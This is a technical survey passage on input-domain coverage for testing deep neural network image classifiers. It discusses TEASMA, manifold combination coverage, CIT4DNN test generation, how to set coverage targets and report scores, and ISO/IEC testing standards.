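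IDC predicted too few faults in all eight cases. The developers say this is because IDC doesn't depend on the network, so images the network gets right still add coverage. A network makes fewer mistakes on its training data than on new data, so a training subset exposes fewer faults than a test subset with the same IDC. A model fitted to the training subsets then predicts too low a fault rate.

The definition of the actual rate probably adds to the gap. Its denominator contains only the faults that at least one image in the full test set can expose, so the full test set's rate is always 100%. In the rough calculation above, 10,000 training images expose 74% of the faults, so a model that had learned this relationship would predict about 74% for MNIST's 10,000 test images. The actual rate of 100% is 1.35 times that prediction, and the measured slope for this network was 1.45.

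An underestimate is the safer error because it leads a tester to collect more tests than necessary. But it also suggests that IDC largely measures the number of images. The developers compared four predictors but left out the number of images, which would be the natural baseline. If it predicted the fault detection rate as well as IDC did, training a VAE would have added nothing.

These experiments did not test IDC's out-of-distribution filter, which the developers left out because they treated each dataset's own test images as in-distribution. Leaving it out also affects the comparison of running times. The whole procedure took about eight times as long with the mutation score as with IDC, and the developers suggest IDC for less critical systems and quicker evaluations. But the filter is by far the slowest part of IDC. At the speed Dola and colleagues measured for likelihood regret on MNIST,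 filtering the 60,000 training images would take about 14 hours, though a tester would only have to do it once.

All the VAEs were β-TCVAEs, the type that fitted the prior worst in Dola and colleagues' comparison, so a better VAE might have given better predictions.

*TEASMA* is still useful because it shows that the same raw score can mean different things for different networks. A mutation score of 0.8 corresponded to a fault detection rate of about 0.2 for one network and 0.8 for another. Some subsets exposed nearly all of a network's faults with a distance-based surprise coverage below 40%. It is therefore sensible to fit a separate model for each network.

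### Choosing tests by manifold combination coverage

Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, used coverage to select tests rather than to score random ones. This avoids the problem that random test sets of equal size have nearly equal coverage. They compared manifold combination coverage with neuron-based criteria on nine networks, three each for digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and steering a car from camera images.

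For each task, they assembled a large pool of images, including digits and photographs with added corruptions such as noise. They went through the pool in the same random order for every criterion, kept an image only if it raised the score, and stopped at 10,000. They also tried starting with the images the network was least certain about. For manifold combination coverage, they divided each of seven latent dimensions into five or six sections. They placed the boundaries so that each section held an equal share of the training images, which avoids relying on the prior.

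The table shows failure-revealing effectiveness, the share of selected tests that the network gets wrong. Each range covers the three networks for a task.

| Selection | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.0–11.5% | 11.2–11.4% | 16.0–17.4% |
| Manifold combination coverage | 7.1–7.7% | 11.2–11.7% | 30.9–65.0% |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | 15.1–26.6% | 10.9–17.8% | Not used |
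| Least certain first, no coverage criterion | 31.0–41.0% | 24.5–43.3% | 55.7–78.3% |

(The random result for one CIFAR-10 network appears in print as 1.1%, which is probably a misprint for 11.1%, so the table leaves it out.)

Selecting tests by manifold combination coverage found fewer mispredictions than random selection on digits and about the same number on CIFAR-10. It did much better only on steering, where the images in the test pool came from different driving conditions than the training images. A criterion that favours unusual positions in the latent space would therefore pick many images that the network had never learned to handle. The experiment had no out-of-distribution filter. Under IDC, a filter might have rejected some of these images, which might have reduced the advantage.

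Choosing the images that the network was least certain about worked far better for finding mispredictions than any coverage criterion, and adding a coverage criterion always reduced the share of mispredictions among the chosen images. A tester who only wants to find mistakes, and has more unlabelled images than anyone can label, is better off choosing images by the network's uncertainty. However, this uncertainty doesn't measure how thorough a test set is.

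Some of the comparisons with neuron-based criteria are unfair. Neuron coverage is so easy to satisfy that the selection ran out of useful images long before reaching 10,000. Its results on digits are as low as 0.1%, probably because the calculation divides by 10,000 regardless of how many images were selected.

Byun and colleagues also measured two other properties:

- Semantic balance compares the labels in the selected set with those in the training data, and equals 1 when the proportions match. Random selection already scored above 0.97 for digits and CIFAR-10. For steering, random selection scored about 0.64, manifold combination coverage 0.76–0.81 and the neuron-based criteria 0.65–0.76.
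- Retraining efficacy is the network's performance after training on 1,000 selected tests in addition to the original data. On digits and CIFAR-10, the criteria mostly differed by less than one percentage point. Manifold combination coverage was worse than the neuron-based criteria on average, and no criterion was consistently best.

The better balance for steering is an advantage, since accuracy on a test set with too many straight roads is misleading. But balance depends only on the labels, so a tester who has them can balance a test set directly.

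The misprediction results are hard to interpret as evidence about faults. Manifold combination coverage discards near-copies, so it could select fewer mispredictions but more distinct ones. Similarly, Byun and colleagues suggest that the uncertain images didn't help retraining more because many of those mispredictions may have had the same cause.

### An experiment that would decide the question

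None of these studies tested IDC with its filter, on test sets of equal size, against clustered faults. *TEASMA* drew 300 subsets at each size, so calculating the correlation between IDC and the fault detection rate separately for each size would be a first step that needs hardly any new work.

That probably wouldn't settle the matter, because random subsets of equal size differ so little. If latent vectors follow the prior, the IDC scores of random sets of 1,000 images typically differ from their average by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A better experiment would create the differences on purpose:

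1. Collect a large pool of labelled images that the network hasn't trained on. Run the out-of-distribution filter on every image once and save the decisions.
2. Build several hundred test sets of the same size with different amounts of variety. Some could contain only a few writing styles or lighting conditions, and others all of them. These differences should come from labels or from how the images were collected. If they came from the VAE's latent space, the design would favour IDC, and VGG-16 features would favour geometric diversity.
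3. Score every test set with IDC, manifold combination coverage, the neuron coverage family, surprise coverage, NLC and geometric diversity. Calculate each score with and without the filter.
4. Cluster the mispredictions in the pool, using features from a network that none of the criteria uses, and count the faults that each test set exposes. Count the mispredictions as well, including the isolated ones that the clustering deletes.
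5. Calculate the correlations separately for each size, and repeat everything for several networks and several retrained VAEs.

With 500 test sets, a correlation of about 0.09 would be statistically significant, so the size of each correlation would matter more than its significance. The comparison should also include the number of classes in the test set, a measure of variety that takes very little compute. If IDC predicted faults no better than the class count, a tester would have no reason to train a VAE.

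The filter needs its own check, because some faults in the pool may appear only in valid images that the filter rejects. A person would have to go through the rejected mispredictions and count those faults separately.

Finally, one could build test sets to maximise each criterion, as Byun and colleagues did, and compare them with random sets of the same size. For a tester deciding which images to label next, the number of extra faults found with the high-coverage sets is more useful than a correlation.

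## Setting a target, filling the gaps and reporting the result

MNIST's 10,000 test images score 59.34% under IDC with 3-way combinations and 20 intervals per dimension. A tester has to decide whether this score is high enough, which images to add if it isn't, and what to report so that others can interpret it.

### Choosing a target

In their dSprites example, Dola and colleagues call a test set adequate when it reaches 100% coverage, and they suggest lowering the target density for less critical systems. Neither idea helps much at these settings, because some combinations in the denominator may match no real image and a lower density only discards more tests. The tester needs a lower coverage target and a reason for choosing it.

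A tester could set the target at the score of a large set of real held-out images, but that score depends heavily on the size of the set. A fairer method is to draw a few hundred random samples from the held-out images, each as large as the test set, and score each one. If the test set scores higher than nearly all of these samples, it is more varied than ordinary data of the same size. This method needs no labels, but it sets a modest standard, and the held-out images probably lack the same rare cases as the training data.

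When testers don't know how many items there are to cover, they can stop once new tests add little coverage, a rule known as saturation. Dola and colleagues describe it as "unable to make absolute statements about test adequacy". The result also depends on the batch size. Suppose a tester uses random images that follow the prior and stops when a batch adds less than one percentage point of coverage. The tester would stop after about 20,000 images, at 92% coverage, with batches of 1,000, but after about 1,700 images, at 20% coverage, with batches of 100.

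Even a properly measured plateau may only mean that the tester has exhausted one source of images. In the dSprites experiment, adding many more images of the two smallest sizes barely raised the score, although four of the six sizes were still missing.

**A predicted fault detection rate.** *TEASMA* converts a coverage score into a predicted share of faults detected, so a tester can choose a rate, such as 90%, and look up the score that predicts it. This is the only one of these targets stated in terms of faults. The procedure requires labelled training images and the network itself, must be refitted after each retraining, and had an average error of 0.18 for IDC.

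It also assumes that the new tests resemble the random subsets used to fit the model. A generated set of 14,658 digits can cover every 3-way combination, while the same number of random images following the prior would cover about 84%. The model would therefore predict the fault detection rate of a much larger random set, without any evidence that the generated images expose that many faults.

Comparing the tests with random samples of equal size seems the best default, because it takes little work and has no stopping threshold to tune. The calibrated target is worth the extra effort when someone has to estimate what share of the faults the tests will find, provided the tests are ordinary images.

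### Filling the gaps

A coverage score is more useful when it comes with a list of the combinations that no test covers. The VAE's decoder can turn these into images:

1. List the uncovered combinations, and start with those that some training image reaches, since real images of them must exist.
2. Choose latent vectors that each cover several missing combinations, and check that they lie inside the target-density shell.
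3. Add random values for the noise dimensions and run each vector through the decoder.
4. Have people label the images and remove any that have no correct label.
5. Run the remaining images through the out-of-distribution detector and the encoder, and calculate the score again.

In the dSprites example, nine of the 20 intervals are missing, and no dimension lacks more than two, so two new vectors can cover them all. The first takes a missing interval from each of the five dimensions, and the second takes the remaining missing interval from four of them and any value in the fifth. Dola and colleagues picked random points in those intervals, filled in the five noise dimensions and decoded the results. The two new images raise one-way coverage from 55% to 100%.

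Together with the three original images, they would still score at most 31% with $t=2$, because each image covers ten of the 160 pairs of intervals.

Filling the gaps in the MNIST test set would take far more work. The test set covers 59.34% of the 160,000 combinations, which leaves about 65,000 uncovered. Each image covers 20 combinations, so a tester would need at least 3,250 new images and people to check them all.

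The last step matters because the encoder may place a decoded image in a different interval from the one the tester chose. If that happens repeatedly, or people can't recognise the images, the combination may not exist in real data. The tester should record it as unreachable instead of counting it as covered. VAE images also tend to be blurry, so a misprediction may be due to the blur. Where possible, it is better to use the decoded image as a guide for finding a similar real one.

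### Generating a complete test set

*CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) also lets a tester generate a whole test set without gaps. It uses a covering array, a table whose rows together contain every $t$-way combination. Each row describes one test with an interval for every latent dimension. CIT4DNN leaves out any row that no latent vector in the target region can satisfy, using the same check on squared coordinates as IDC. It then draws one latent vector from each row's intervals and decodes it.

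A random point from a valid row can still miss the target region, so a solver moves it if needed. In the two-dimensional example with radii of 2.90 and 3.26, one row requires a first coordinate between −0.67 and 0 and a second above 0.67. If the random point is too close to the origin, the solver searches for squared coordinates that fit the row and have a sum between 8.40 and 10.60. It finds 0.04 and 9, which give the point (−0.2, 3).

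The rarest region in the experiments is the difference between the shells for densities of 0.999999 and 0.9999 and holds about 0.01% of the prior's probability. It consists of two thin layers, one near the origin and one far from it, and CIT4DNN builds a covering array for each.

Swapping the columns of an array gives another valid array, because every dimension has the same prior and the same intervals. Nine latent dimensions allow up to 362,880 column orders, so a tester can generate a second or third complete set with almost no extra work.

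Dola and colleagues compared CIT4DNN with three alternatives:

- Random draws from the prior also reached 100% 3-way coverage of the central 99% of the distribution. For digits they took 137 seconds, against 15 for CIT4DNN, because they needed about seven times as many images. In the rare region, an hour of random sampling produced 1.5 billion points, of which only 158,000 lay in the region, and they covered 88% of the combinations. CIT4DNN covered all of them with about 16,000 points in 74 seconds.
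- SINVAD, which searches a VAE's latent space for images that a classifier gets wrong, ran for five hours per dataset on a graphics processor. CIT4DNN reached about five times its coverage in the central region in under 15 minutes on an ordinary processor. SINVAD found more faults on digits, 842 against 671, until a second set from the same array brought CIT4DNN's total to 1,339.
- DeepHyperion-CS, which varies features that people have named, ran for an hour on digits. CIT4DNN ran for less than two minutes, and its central and rare images together filled more of a map of slant, brightness and a third named feature.

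The third comparison is the most informative because it measures variety with features that CIT4DNN doesn't use. The coverage comparisons favour CIT4DNN because it is the only one of these methods that aims for 3-way coverage. Its 100% coverage also applies to the latent points, not the decoded images.

"Faults" here are disagreements between two networks trained on the same data. When two classifiers disagree on an image with a correct label, at least one of them is wrong, so on real test images they can't disagree more often than the sum of their error rates. The first column of numbers gives this limit, calculated from the networks' reported accuracies, and the other columns give the share of generated images on which the networks disagreed.

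| Dataset | Limit for real test images | Generated, central 99% | Generated, rare region |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.4% | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 14.2% | 24.4% | 27.0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 8.3% | 18.6% | 24.6% |

Disagreement rose from 12.9% in the central region to 17.0% in the rare region on runway images, but stayed at 6.0% on simulated driving images. Dola and colleagues conclude that faults become denser as inputs become less probable.

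The table suggests another explanation. Even in the central region, the networks disagreed at about twice the highest rate possible on real test images, so many of the generated images may be hard to label or have no correct label. That problem would probably be worse in the rare region. Dola and colleagues measured how realistic the images were only in the central region, and they expect images far enough from the center to stop resembling the training data. Having people label a few hundred disagreements from each region would show how many are real faults.

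A high disagreement count is also not a reason to prefer coverage-based generation. With 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images each, CIT4DNN produced 2,696 disagreements, while the method in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, which doesn't try to cover latent combinations, produced 4,726.

### What to report with the score

The formal definition of IDC has six settings, namely the detector, the encoder, the combinatorial measure, $t$, the target density and the intervals. This isn't quite enough to interpret a score. A complete report would include:

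- the VAE's type, training data, image size and number of latent dimensions, preferably with a copy of the trained model
- the threshold for noise dimensions and how many dimensions remain
- the number of intervals and where their boundaries lie
- the value of $t$ and the kind of combinatorial coverage
- the target density
- the out-of-distribution detector, its threshold and the outliers used to set it
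- the number of tests supplied, and how many the detector and the shell each rejected
- the average score of random real images in a sample of the same size.

For the MNIST test set, two sentences can report most of this: "The 10,000 test images reached 59.34% total 3-way coverage, with 20 equal-probability intervals and a target density of 0.9999. The VAE was a β-TCVAE with six latent dimensions, all above the noise threshold of 0.01, and we used no out-of-distribution detector."

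The noise threshold can determine the coverage score. One of the β-TCVAEs for Fashion-MNIST has 16 latent dimensions, and only four of them carry features. If a tester forgets to drop the other 12, and the latent means in those dimensions always fall in the middle two of 20 intervals, tests can cover at most 10% of the interval combinations in a triple with one noise dimension, 1% with two and 0.1% with three. Only four of the 560 triples contain no noise dimension, so the highest possible score is about 2.5%.

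The choice of detector has a smaller effect. For the 2,000 generated CIFAR-10 tests, with $t=3$ and 20 intervals, the number of accepted tests limits the score to 23.1% with input complexity and 20.4% with ODIN. Without the rejection counts, a reader can't tell whether a low score came from repetitive tests or a strict filter.

### Using the score in a safety argument

Dola and colleagues tested three digit classifiers, including LeNet-1 (97.88% accuracy) and LeNet-5 (98.53%), which mispredicted 212 and 147 of the 10,000 test images. Both have an IDC score of 59.34%, because IDC doesn't depend on the network under test unless the detector does.

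This independence lets a customer choose the tests and publish the tests' coverage score before any supplier has built a network, then use the same tests to compare suppliers. If a developer retrains a network on the same data, the labels, filter decisions and coverage score remain valid, and only the test results need updating.

It also means the score can't show whether a network has got worse. A retrained network might fail on every dark image its predecessor handled correctly, without changing the coverage. The score would also stay the same if developers added the failed tests to the training data. The network would then pass those tests partly because it had seen them, so they would no longer be fair evidence of how it handles new images.

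If developers add snow scenes to a driving network's training set, the coverage score stays the same even though the network's intended domain has grown, and the old detector may reject snowy tests. They then have to retrain the VAE and reset the detector, and the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones.

Covering a combination is also weak evidence that the network handles it correctly. At 59.34% coverage, the 10,000 MNIST images test each covered 3-way combination only about twice on average. A safety argument should therefore also include error rates, for example for each interval of each latent dimension. If the images were spread evenly, each interval would hold about 500 of them, enough to notice a serious weakness.

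International standards offer little support for a score like IDC. The technical report TR 29119-11 (ISO/IEC, 2020) has a clause titled "Test coverage measures for neural networks". Under white-box testing, it lists neuron, threshold, sign change, value change, sign-sign and layer coverage, starting at clause 9.2.2. The nearest heading to input-domain coverage is "Combinatorial testing", the first clause under black-box testing in the contents list from DIN, the German standards body. None of the black-box or white-box headings refers to learned features. The Johner Institute's *ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 on testing AI/ML software* criticises the report for giving each coverage measure only a couple of sentences and not explaining how valid it is for different inputs and architectures.

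The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025), is newer. Clauses 7.4.3 and 7.4.4 of its final draft are titled "Common test coverage measures" and "Specialist test coverage measures", and neither title specifies a measure. The specification tells testers to choose their techniques according to the system's risks. A tester could therefore start from a risk, such as a driving network failing on an unusual combination of lighting and road shape, and propose IDC to check that the tests include such combinations. The tester would then have to show that the VAE represents lighting and road shape.
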